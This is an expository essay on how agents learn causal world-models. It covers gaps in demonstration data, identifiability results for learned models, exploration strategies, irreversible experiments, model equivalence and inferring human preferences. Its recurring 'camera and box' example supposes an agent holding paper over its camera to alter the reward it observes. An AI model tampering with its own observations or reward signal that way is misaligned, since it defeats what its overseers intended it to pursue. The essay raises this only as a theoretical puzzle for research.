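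The demonstrator may never try some actions. Suppose there are two buttons, and the demonstrator always presses the left one, which gives 0. An environment where the right button also gives 0 then produces the same recordings as one where it gives 1.

The other gap can remain even if the demonstrator tries everything. Suppose the demonstrator can see a coin that the recording leaves out, and presses the right button whenever it shows heads. The outcome may depend on the button or only on the coin. These two possibilities match the pair of lamp worlds, with the demonstrator's choice in place of X. Pressing the right button gives an outcome of 1 with probability 1 if the outcome depends on the button, and 0.5 if it depends only on the coin.

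Yu also gives conditions under which recordings are enough. Each action we want to evaluate must have some chance of being taken in every relevant situation. No factor missing from the recorded history $H$ may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. And the recorded outcome must be the one the action would produce if we chose it ourselves. Then, for a given history, the outcome frequencies in the data match those we would get by choosing the action: $P(Y \mid H, A=a) = P(Y \mid H, do(A=a))$.

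Hidden causes are less likely to mislead an agent that learns from its own actions. Its policy uses only the history and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so hidden causes can affect its actions only through the history. Actions it has never tried are still a problem, which is why the camera and the box remain tied.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think the conditions hold in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot experiments. The conditions generally fail for world-models trained on videos of people, because nobody recorded the actions and another program has to estimate them from the images. Yu and colleagues recommend a direct test, which is to return the robot to the same state several times, have it take different actions, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

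### When one experiment is enough

A second theorem by Yu shows how valuable a single intervention can be. The demonstrator always takes a familiar action, which gives a reward of 0.5. An untried action gives 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. A learner who knows only the recordings has to choose once.

If the learner takes the untried action with probability $p$, its expected loss compared with the best choice is $(1-p)/2$ in the good environment and $p/2$ in the bad one. The larger of these two losses is smallest when $p = 0.5$, where both are 0.25. So no method of learning from the recordings can guarantee an expected loss below 0.25. A learner that imitates the demonstrator has $p = 0$ and may lose 0.5. But a learner that has seen the result of the untried action once knows which environment it is in and can avoid any loss.

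The example is designed so that one experiment is enough, since the learner knows in advance that only two environments are possible, and the untried action always gives the same result. In the lamp worlds, one morning with both lamps on would only have doubled the odds. Yu's calculation also omits the reward lost by experimenting, which in the bad environment is the 0.5 that the familiar action would have given.

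Some environments require many more experiments. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of environments with $n$ variables in which a program of fixed length can answer the questions about passive data, but describing the effects of interventions can take on the order of $n^2$ bits. If the variables are binary, an experiment that reads all of them provides at most $n$ bits, so an agent that knew nothing else would need on the order of $n$ experiments. A simplicity prior would not reduce this number, because it favours a short causal model that fits the passive data, and in these environments the true effects have no short description.

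### What learned world-models can recover

The lamps are variables that anyone can see, but a robot with a camera gets millions of pixels and must first find the variables behind them, such as its joint angles. A model of the pixels that mixes these variables up could make planning very hard.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict a compact code for the next image instead of its pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a version called LeJEPA. Its training gives similar codes to images that are close in time. It also makes the codes as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so that the network can't succeed by giving every image the same code.

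They assume that the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian and that each changes from one image to the next by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The theorem is that the best possible code is then a rotation or reflection of the true variables. A rotation remains because a cloud of independent Gaussian points looks the same from every direction. It doesn't matter for planning if the costs are unaffected by rotation, as with the distance to a goal.

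The proof compares linear features with nonlinear ones. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, while a quadratic feature of it has a correlation of 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinearity in the code therefore makes successive codes less alike, so the best code is linear. Requiring the codes to be Gaussian then restricts the linear maps to rotations and reflections. Klindt and colleagues also prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this result holds within the class of worlds they consider.

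They tested the method on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, the match between code and angles reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. When they instead used 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm, R² never rose above 0.5. Both tests used the same arm and the same kind of images, but the policy kept the arm in a small part of the space of possible positions.

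Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data by something close to a random walk. That seems sensible, but the Reacher result doesn't show that pursuing a goal caused the problem, because the policy's data broke several assumptions at once. The angles weren't Gaussian, one joint moved more than the other, and the angles wrapped around at the joint limits.

Finding the joint angles is also only part of the job, because the agent needs to know how its actions change them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the theory to a model with actions. They assume that the hidden state follows

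$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \text{noise},$$

where $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ describes the effect of the action $a_t$.

Suppose there is one hidden variable, whose next value is $A z_t + B a_t$ plus noise, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0.3$, and the agent always chooses $a_t = z_t$. The next state is then $0.8 z_t$ plus noise. A model with $A = 0.8$ and $B = 0$, in which actions do nothing, fits equally well. If the state is 1 and we set the action to −1, the true model predicts 0.2 on average and the rival predicts 0.8. The agent never takes that action in that state, so its data can't separate $A$ from $B$.

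The solution is for the agent to take different actions in the same state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the best model recovers both the hidden state and the average effect of every action, up to a rotation.

1. The least predictable direction of the hidden state must still be more predictable than any curved feature. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shares of the state's variance that can be predicted from the previous state and action, this means $\lambda_{\min} > \lambda_{\max}^2$.
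2. Once the state is known, the action must still vary in every direction.

Under the first condition, the argument about curved features used for LeJEPA also applies. The second condition gives every action some probability in every state, so a continuous model that is right on the agent's data must be right everywhere.

A little random variation in the agent's actions is enough in theory to decide between models, but in practice it can be very weak evidence. If the random part of the action has standard deviation $\sigma$, a model with an average squared error of $\delta$ on the agent's usual actions can have an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ on a wider range of actions, which is a hundred times larger when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with four ways of turning hidden states into observations. With no random variation, models predicted the results of the usual actions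 accurately and those of other actions badly. Plans made with these models ended far from their goals, but planning improved as the actions became more varied.

This theorem doesn't cover the camera and the box, because it assumes that each observation reveals the whole hidden state, and an agent whose camera is blocked can't see the number on the box. Also, although Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, an action ten standard deviations from the usual one would practically never happen. An agent that jitters its arm slightly will learn a lot about its arm, but probably not where its reward comes from.

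### Actions and interventions

A robot can turn its motors, but to carry out the intervention do(*X* = 1), it has to discover which movements set *X* and whether they disturb anything else. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, trained small neural networks to deal with this problem.

Three lights can be linked in a chain or a fork. In a chain, the first light sets off the second, which sets off the third. In a fork, the first sets off the second after one step and the third after two. If the second light never comes on by itself, the lights come on in the same pattern either way. Switching on the second light directly would distinguish the two, because the third would follow only in the chain. Lansdell's network could not distinguish such models by observing undisturbed lights, but it learned to do so after a few thousand trials when it could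 perturb the lights itself. It also learned to do so when something else perturbed the lights and it could observe which one was perturbed.

Another of his tasks was an escape room on a five-by-five grid, where one of three buttons opened a door. The network first observed an object bounce around for 20 steps and sometimes hit the correct button. It then had 10 steps to get out, too few to try the buttons one after another. After about 200,000 trials, it usually went to the correct button and then to the door. So an agent can sometimes use accidents as experiments, provided that whatever causes the accidents doesn't also affect the outcome in some other way.

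Even with an arm, the agent with the camera might need some practice before it could block the view without disturbing the box.

### Why a reward-maximiser may stop testing

AIXI's calculation includes what the agent would learn from each action, so it runs any experiment that it estimates is worth running. That estimate depends on the prior.

Yu's two actions make a simple example if the agent can choose repeatedly. The familiar action gives 0.5 each time. The untried action gives 1 each time in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. Suppose the agent discounts the future, so that a reward is worth 0.9 times as much for each step it has to wait. Taking the familiar action forever is then worth

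$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 5.$$

If the agent tries the other action, it gets a total worth 10 in the good environment. In the bad one, it gets nothing at first and then goes back to the familiar action, for a total of 4.5. With probability $p$ for the good environment, it should try the new action if

$$10p + 4.5(1-p) > 5,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

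An agent that starts with $p$ at 5 per cent will take the familiar action. The reward of 0.5 is equally probable in both environments, so $p$ stays at 5 per cent and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the environment is good, the agent never finds out and gives up half a point at every step.

The agent is reasoning correctly, because trying the new action is a slightly bad bet given its prior and its discounting. But a simplicity prior can easily make $p$ this low. If the program for the good environment is four bits longer than the program for the bad one, $p$ is 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A more patient agent, for which each step of waiting reduced a reward's value by only 1 per cent, would experiment whenever $p$ was above about 1 per cent.

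### Agents that explore more

William Thompson proposed a different rule in 1933, while considering how to choose between medical treatments. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model at random, according to the probability it currently gives each. It then acts as if that model were true, updates its probabilities on the results, and draws again. In a complicated environment, it has to keep each drawn model for a while, because some plans take many steps to produce results.

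If $p$ is 5 per cent, such an agent draws the good environment about once in 20 draws, and then tries the new action. The chance that it has not tried the action after 60 draws is less than 5 per cent. If the environment turns out to be bad, the agent loses half a point once. The agent thus occasionally tests a model to which it gives a small probability, and stops testing it if the results count against it.

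An agent using Thompson sampling draws a model and follows the best plan under it, so it reaches situations where the models' predictions differ only if that plan happens to lead there. It may never distinguish two models that have the same optimal actions, although this needn't reduce its reward.

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter designed agents that look for disagreements directly. Their knowledge-seeking agents ignore external reward and try to learn as much as possible about which environment they are in. An early version by Orseau preferred observations that it had considered improbable. This works if the environment is deterministic, but in a noisy one the agent could spend its life watching coin tosses, each long sequence of which is very improbable. The later version measures the expected change in the agent's beliefs:

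$$G(a) = \sum_{o} \xi(o \mid h,a) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h,a,o)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid h,a,o)}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability of model $\nu$ before the action, $w(\nu \mid h,a,o)$ is its probability after the result, and $\xi$ is the agent's overall prediction. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones.

Suppose the agent gives the coin world and the copying world a probability of one half each. If it switches lamp X on, it expects to find Y on with probability 0.75. Finding Y on would raise the probability of the copying world to 2/3, a change of 0.08 bits. With probability 0.25, Y will be off, which would prove that this is the coin world, a change of 1 bit. The expected gain is about 0.31 bits. Watching the undisturbed lamps has an expected gain of zero because both models predict their state equally well, even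 though it is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

A pure knowledge-seeker will not do much useful work. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a compromise called Inq, which pursues reward most of the time but is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. In any computable environment, Inq's prospects for future reward are guaranteed to eventually become as good as those of an agent that knows the environment, as long as Inq plans only a bounded distance ahead. Like AIXI, the general version is an ideal, but the method worked in experiments with small classes of models.

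### Tests that cannot be undone

The guarantee for Inq is limited because it compares the agent's prospects only with the best available from wherever the agent has ended up. A robot that has driven off a cliff still meets the guarantee if no robot could do better from the bottom of that cliff.

In Yu's example, a failed experiment lost the agent half a point. If the untried action instead breaks the machine in the bad environment, making all later rewards zero, then trying it is worth 10 in the good environment and nothing in the bad one. The agent should therefore try it only if $10p > 5$. The required probability of the good environment rises from 9 per cent to 50 per cent, and being more patient no longer lowers it. A reward-maximising Bayesian agent takes this into account, but one that uses Thompson sampling does not. With $p$ at 5 per cent, it will eventually draw the good environment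 and try the action, with a 95 per cent chance of losing all later rewards.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that this problem is general. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. However well it is doing, its history also fits some other environment where a neglected course of action would bring more reward, and an agent that never checks will do badly there. It follows that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the agent has no prospect of near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that knew it had this prospect could safely stop exploring.

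So settling every tie that an experiment could settle can leave an agent unable to use the answers. An agent might avoid some of the danger by learning from other people's accidents, as Lansdell's network learned from the bouncing object, or by experimenting in a simulator. But recordings of accidents have the gaps that Yu describes, and a simulator can only show what would happen if its builders' model were correct.

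Some ties would also remain after unlimited experiments. Suppose a hidden fair coin turns lamp Y on if it lands heads and off if it lands tails, regardless of lamp X. In a rival world, the coin works the same way when X is off, but the rule is reversed when X is on. In both worlds, Y is on half the time whatever anyone does to X, and knowing whether one lamp is on doesn't help predict the other. Now suppose X is off and Y is on. If X had been on instead, Y would still have been on in the first world but off in the rival.

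Nobody can check this, because today's coin has already landed and tomorrow's toss will be a new one. In Pearl's terms, this is a question about imagining. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that the effects of interventions settle such questions only in special cases, such as a fully deterministic world. If the agent can only switch the lamps and look at them, the two worlds belong to the third grade of underdetermination. Every action then has an expected information gain of zero about which world the agent is in, so even a knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to investigate.

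## The view that equivalent models need not be told apart

An agent might reasonably stop trying to find out which of two worlds it lives in if no action could ever reveal the answer. Van Fraassen took a similar view of Newtonian universes that differ only in their constant absolute velocity, and computer scientists have since defined exactly when two states or two models count as the same.

If two world-models make the same predictions for every possible sequence of actions, any policy has the same expected total reward on both, so the policy that is best on one is best on the other. An agent that wants only the reward it receives would therefore gain nothing from learning which model is true, and any reward it gave up to find out would be wasted.

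Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, start from the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, in which a computer reads the signals that leave the brain and sends back plausible sensations, so the brain can't tell that it has no body. Rosas and colleagues want to test AI systems in simulated worlds before release, but accurate simulations take a lot of computation. A simulation for a simple robot needs only the right relation between the robot's actions and what it then observes, not the quantum physics of the whole planet. A designer can therefore choose freely among all the simulations that get this relation right.

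### Merging hidden states

Suppose a coffee machine has two water tanks and switches between them by itself. An agent can press the button or refill the machine, and it sees only whether coffee comes out. A press gives a cup, worth a reward of 1, if either tank is in use, and nothing if the machine is empty. The chances for the machine's next state after a press are:

| State before the press | Left tank | Right tank | Empty |
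|---|---|---|---|
| Left tank | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Right tank | 10% | 70% | 20% |

An empty machine stays empty until the agent refills it, and refilling always puts the left tank into use.

The two rows differ only in how they divide the same 80 per cent between the tanks. Whichever tank is in use, a press gives a cup and has a 20 per cent chance of leaving the machine empty. We can therefore merge the two states into one, "full", and the smaller model makes exactly the same predictions.

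Computer scientists call this kind of merger a bisimulation. It sorts states into groups such that any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group satisfy

$$P(y, C \mid s, a) = P(y, C \mid s', a)$$

for every action $a$, every output $y$ (an observation and reward) and every group $C$ that the next state might belong to.

This is the strictest of the definitions, and it separates some states that no agent could distinguish. For example, one kiosk might sell printed scratch cards, half of which are winners from the start, while another sells electronic cards that draw their result when scratched and win half the time. Customers have the same chance of winning at either kiosk. But a printed card is either in a state where it is certain to win or in one where it is certain to lose, while an electronic card is in a state where it has an even chance. The definition puts these three states in different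 groups, so it puts the two kiosks in different groups as well.

### States made of predictions

Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh developed predictive state representations, which treat the two kiosks as the same. In this approach, the agent's state is a set of predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

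A single prediction is enough for the coffee machine. Let $p$ be the probability that the next press gives a cup. The probability that the next two presses both give one is then $0.8p$, and the predictions for longer tests follow in the same way. The value of $p$ is 1 just after a refill, 0.8 after a press that gave a cup, and 0 after a press that gave nothing. The agent can track these three values without assuming anything about tanks.

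Rosas and colleagues note that grouping histories by their predictions gives the same result as merging them by bisimulation. The two methods give different results only when applied to hidden states, as they do for the kiosks.

### The smallest world-model

A model of the coffee machine needs three states if the agent has to work out the current state from its history, but only two if the state can stay hidden. Rosas and colleagues prove different results about these two kinds of model.

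The first kind includes any model whose current state carries no information about the future beyond what is in the history. If two such models produce the same observations, merging all the bisimilar states in each gives the same model, apart from the names of the states. Each state of the merged model is a group of histories that lead to the same predictions, and no smaller model of this kind produces the same observations. Agents that began with very different but equivalent models of this kind could therefore all reduce them to the same one without a simplicity prior.

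Hidden states are a harder case. Suppose there may be a prize behind each of two doors, and the agent can open only one door per round. There are four hidden states: no prize, a prize on the left only, a prize on the right only, and prizes behind both. No two of these are bisimilar. But for every test, the prediction when both doors have prizes equals the prediction for a left prize plus the prediction for a right prize minus the prediction for no prize. For opening the left door and finding a prize, this is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

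So only three of the four lists of predictions are independent. Rosas and colleagues report that if all of a model's states have independent lists, no smaller model can match it from every starting state. (If the starting state is known, some states may be unnecessary.) If the lists are not independent, one can always find a smaller model by allowing negative "probabilities", here a weight of −1 on the state with no prize. The smaller model gives correct predictions, but nobody can simulate it by drawing states at random, and it is hard to say what its states mean. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest hidden-state model without negative probabilities, even when there is one whose states all have independent lists.

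All these mergers require knowing the probabilities of what would follow every possible action, including actions the agent has never tried. They can remove a difference that no experiment would reveal, but an agent can't use them to decide whether to merge the box and camera models when nobody has yet held up a sheet of paper.

### Models that give the same values

An agent that plans may not even need correct predictions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many planning methods use a model for only one calculation:

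$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Here $v$ gives each state a score, $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if this calculation gives the same result on both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a train is equally likely to take the agent to station A, with a score of 10, or station B, with a score of 0. A model on which the train always goes to station C, with a score of 5, is wrong about every journey. But with no immediate reward and a discount of 0.9, this model and the correct one both give the journey a value of 4.5. If we add a second scoring function that gives A a score of 1 and the other stations 0, the correct model gives a value of 0.45 and the wrong one gives 0, so the models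 are no longer equivalent.

Every new policy or function can rule out more models in this way. In a world with ten states, two actions and known rewards, a suitable choice of two policies and ten functions leaves only the true model. Grimm and colleagues therefore want to include only the policies and functions that the agent will use. Among the models that remain, they would accept the simplest because it is easier to learn or store, and they don't have to claim that it is more likely to be true.

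In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues dropped the separate choice of functions and defined two models as equivalent if every policy in a chosen set has the same long-run value on both. Even when the set contains all policies, many models can be equivalent to the real environment, because a model may be completely wrong about things that don't affect reward, such as the background of an image. Any policy that is optimal on one of these models is also optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, in effect trains its model towards this kind of equivalence.

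### Which differences to ignore

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, build the same tolerance into the definition of identifiability. Under their strict definition, two candidate models that assign the same probabilities to the available data must be identical, but Kori and Russo think this is rarely the right target. Suppose a robot's model stores a red block in its first slot and a blue block in its second, and a rival model stores them in reverse. If each model also records which slot each action affects, the two can make the same predictions and lead to the same decisions.

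They therefore first choose an equivalence relation, written $\sim$, that covers the differences one is willing to ignore. A class of models is identifiable up to that relation if

$$P_D(W_1) = P_D(W_2) \;\Rightarrow\; W_1 \sim W_2,$$

where $P_D(W)$ is the probability distribution that model $W$ gives to data collected in a stated way $D$. For objects, the relation might allow any reordering. For a vector of hidden variables, it might allow stretching and rotation, much like the leftover rotation in the theorems about learned world-models.

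Kori and Russo argue that the relation should preserve whatever reasoning the model is for. We could treat the box and camera models as the same if we only wanted to forecast rewards from an undisturbed camera, but not if the agent had to decide whether to hold up the paper.

### When a new action arrives

Suppose a technician adds a button to the coffee machine that draws water only from the left tank. The button gives a cup if the left tank is in use and nothing if the right tank is, so the two states are no longer bisimilar. The agent lost no evidence by merging them, because it could not have told from its record which tank was in use. But its model now has a single "full" state in which the new button works only sometimes, and the agent must split that state again to predict the results well.

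The box and the camera present a harder problem because the important action may be available from the start. Every policy that leaves the camera alone has the same value on both models, but the policy of holding up the sheet of paper has a different value on each. Grimm and colleagues warn that leaving even one policy out of the set can break their guarantee, since the omitted policy may be the only optimal one. If reward comes from what the camera sees, holding up the paper could be that policy. An agent that chose its set of policies based on its past behaviour would leave it out.

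### What an adaptable agent has to know

An agent that must cope with many changes to its environment can ignore far fewer differences between models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about how much such an agent needs to know.

In the coin world, a hidden coin sets lamps X and Y, while in the copying world the coin sets X and Y copies X. An agent that cannot see the lamps may either bet that Y is on, which pays 1 if it is right, or take a sure 0.7. While nobody touches the lamps, the bet is worth 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent should take the 0.7. If we switch X on and tell the agent, the bet is still worth 0.5 in the coin world but 1 in the copying world. An agent that chooses well in whichever world it inhabits will then take the 0.7 in the coin world and bet in the copying world, so we could find out from its choice which world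 it is in.

We can also use the agent's choices to measure a probability. Suppose Y is always off when we switch X off, and on with an unknown probability $q$ when we switch X on. If we switch X on with probability $\alpha$, the bet is worth $\alpha q$, so a well-informed agent starts betting when $\alpha q$ passes 0.7. If it starts at $\alpha = 0.875$, then $q$ is 0.8. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the proof repeats this measurement with different interventions until it recovers the whole causal model.

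The theorem rests on several assumptions.

1. The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the environment.
2. We know the agent's utility function, which gives the value of each outcome.
3. Somebody tells the agent which intervention has taken place.
4. The agent has low regret under all local interventions and random mixtures of them. Regret is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy, and a local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for example by fixing or flipping its value.
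5. The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the policies of an agent with no regret determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility. If the agent has a little regret, we can still recover an approximate model, but its errors grow in proportion to the regret and it may miss weak causal links.

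The first assumption is a real limitation because it excludes most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The second assumption is hard to give up because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model when the goal is unknown. The third is less restrictive than it looks, because telling the agent about the change only makes its task easier.

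The theorem doesn't require the agent to resolve differences that never affect a decision. It doesn't cover variables that have no effect on utility, and its "almost all" excludes some environments where a variable changes the spread of utility but not its average, so the best decision stays the same. But if the set of interventions is this large, nearly every causal link among the variables that affect utility matters to some decision.

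The theorem also does not show how an agent could get this knowledge. Passive data fit the coin world and the copying world equally well, so no training method that uses only such data can guarantee a good choice after somebody switches X on.

### New goals in an old environment

Changing the agent's goal is less demanding than changing its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent given a goal with several steps, such as reaching one place and then another. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must see the full state and follow a deterministic policy. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

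They prove that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 501 steps.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For instance, to estimate how often pulling a lever opens a door, we could have the agent choose between making the door open more than 60 times in 100 pulls and making it open 60 times or fewer. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so we can narrow down the probability by repeating the choice with other cut-offs. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can work for agents that optimize only the immediate result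 of their next action, since such an agent can be optimal without representing the transition probabilities.

They also tried a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

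This theorem is compatible with ignoring some causal differences. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. To achieve any goal in this environment, the agent needs to know only the probability of each next pair of values given the current pair and its action. A model in which Y affects X instead can give the same probabilities. The agent can therefore achieve new goals without knowing which variable affects the other, but it needs to know this to cope with interventions on X.

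The theorem assumes full observation, so it does not apply to the camera and the box. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes, and proves that agents with a narrower range of goals also contain enough information to recover a model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that are not told their task or environment, so anything they know about either must be in their memory. These theorems show that someone could work out a model from an agent's choices, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

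### Goals about things the agent never observes

The argument for ignoring undetectable differences assumed that the agent wants only the reward it receives. But people often want things they will never observe. For example, someone in Dominica may give money to prevent malaria in Africa without ever seeing the result.

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a simple example of how this view can fail. An agent has two actions and sees the same thing after either one. On the first hypothesis, the first action puts the world into a state worth 1, and the second puts it into a state worth 0. On the other hypothesis, the values are reversed. No sequence of actions can provide evidence for one hypothesis over the other, yet the best action differs between them. If the hypotheses are equally probable, every policy has an expected value of 0.5 per step, while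 an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 1.

A predictive state representation would merge the good state with the bad one because their predictions are the same. A simplicity prior would at least lead the agent to choose. If the program for the first hypothesis were one bit shorter, the agent would give it a probability of 2/3 and always take the first action. It would then get 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and never learn which.

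Kosoy's example has this problem because the goal assigns different values to states with no observable difference, as if the donor cared about a being whose existence changed nothing in the world. She proposes to define rewards only on what she calls instrumental states. Two situations share an instrumental state if every course of action has the same observable consequences in both. The value of a mixture must also be the average of the values of its parts. An unscratched electronic card is indistinguishable from a printed one that is equally likely to win or lose, so its value must be halfway between those of a winner and a loser.

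Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate, correct on average, of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The agent need not see its reward as it acts. A robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight may recognise the metals at once without knowing which is heavier, and it can find out by weighing some. The experiment may also destroy what the agent has made. Kosoy imagines an agent using levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box, where opening the shutter to look ruins the work.

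This restriction excludes some goals that seem sensible. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet to save somebody's life. Kosoy represents the robot's destruction by a special observation that it receives forever afterwards, whether or not the person survives. Both outcomes are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a sacrifice that works to one that fails. She could let the reward depend on what happens after the robot's destruction, but then the robot could never learn from its own experience which sacrifices succeed. It would have to rely on its prior or on advice from people who can still see the result.

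## The view that neither data nor simplicity is enough

A robot that relies on people's advice needs some idea of what those people want, and it might try to infer this from their behavior. Some researchers think that no amount of observation can settle the question, even when combined with a preference for simple explanations. If they are right, some explanations will remain tied until somebody adds a further assumption.

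### Planners and rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes somebody's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people will pay more for a box of chocolates if they have just been thinking about a high number. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers what a program could infer about a person without knowing in advance how rational the person is.

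Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person with a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the program is given $\pi$ in full, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Compatible pairs are therefore tied in the third grade of underdetermination, at least for a program whose only data is behaviour.

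Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because every reward function forms a compatible pair with a planner that ignores its input and produces $\pi$.

Suppose Vera always chooses curry over pasta and pasta over salad. The natural explanation is that she likes curry best and picks what she likes. But we can also explain her choices by reversing all the rewards and pairing them with a planner that picks the lowest one.

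| | Curry | Pasta | Salad | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural split | 1 | 0 | −1 | the highest reward |
| Reversed split | −1 | 0 | 1 | the lowest reward |

Both splits predict her choice from every menu. The same trick works for any planner, however odd. If we define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If Vera orders salad on Mondays because she misreads the menu, the reversed split can also reproduce those orders. A helper that accepted the reversed split would try to bring her salad every night.

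### How simple the wrong splits are

A simplicity prior gives little reason to prefer the natural split to the reversed one, because a program for the reversed split needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three splits directly from the behaviour and call them degenerate.

1. The planner always follows $\pi$, and the reward is zero whatever happens.
2. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else.
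3. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are those of the previous split with a minus sign.

If the first split were right, Vera would want nothing, and if the second were right, she would want only to do whatever she was going to do anyway.

Let $(p^*, R^*)$ be the compatible pair with the shortest program. Applying $p^*$ to $R^*$ gives $\pi$, and a few short steps turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate splits. If those steps add at most $c$ bits in the chosen programming language, then

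$$K(\text{degenerate split}) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c.$$

So no split can be more than $c$ bits simpler than a degenerate one. (This assumes a reasonable language, since somebody could design one in which the program for the true split was a single 0.)

This is weaker than it may sound, because if the minus signs add 10 bits, the natural split still starts out about a thousand times more probable than the reversed one. A simplicity prior favors the degenerate splits over the true one only if the true split is noticeably longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give several reasons.

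A true split must contain a lot of detail about human error. It must imply, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. The degenerate splits have no such detail, and in the first two the person never falls short of what they want.

People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one true split between people's wants and their mistakes therefore seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make that split, without success.

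Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the prior also penalises slow programs, the first degenerate split still does well because it takes barely longer to run than $\pi$. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, a program could meet that requirement by using one degenerate split in some situations and another in the rest.

### Whether the true split might be the simplest

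One reply to this argument accepts the inequality and rejects the conjecture. Every degenerate split contains $\pi$, so its program has to generate $\pi$. Perhaps the shortest way to do that is to run Vera's real planner on her real reward function. Each degenerate split's program would then be the true split's program plus some extra code, so a search for the shortest program would find the true split first.

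If so, the true split could be very complicated and still be the simplest available. It doesn't matter that the split contains more information than the behaviour, because so does any program that generates the behaviour. The long search for a method is also weak evidence, since physicists have been looking for the laws of nature for centuries and still haven't found them all.

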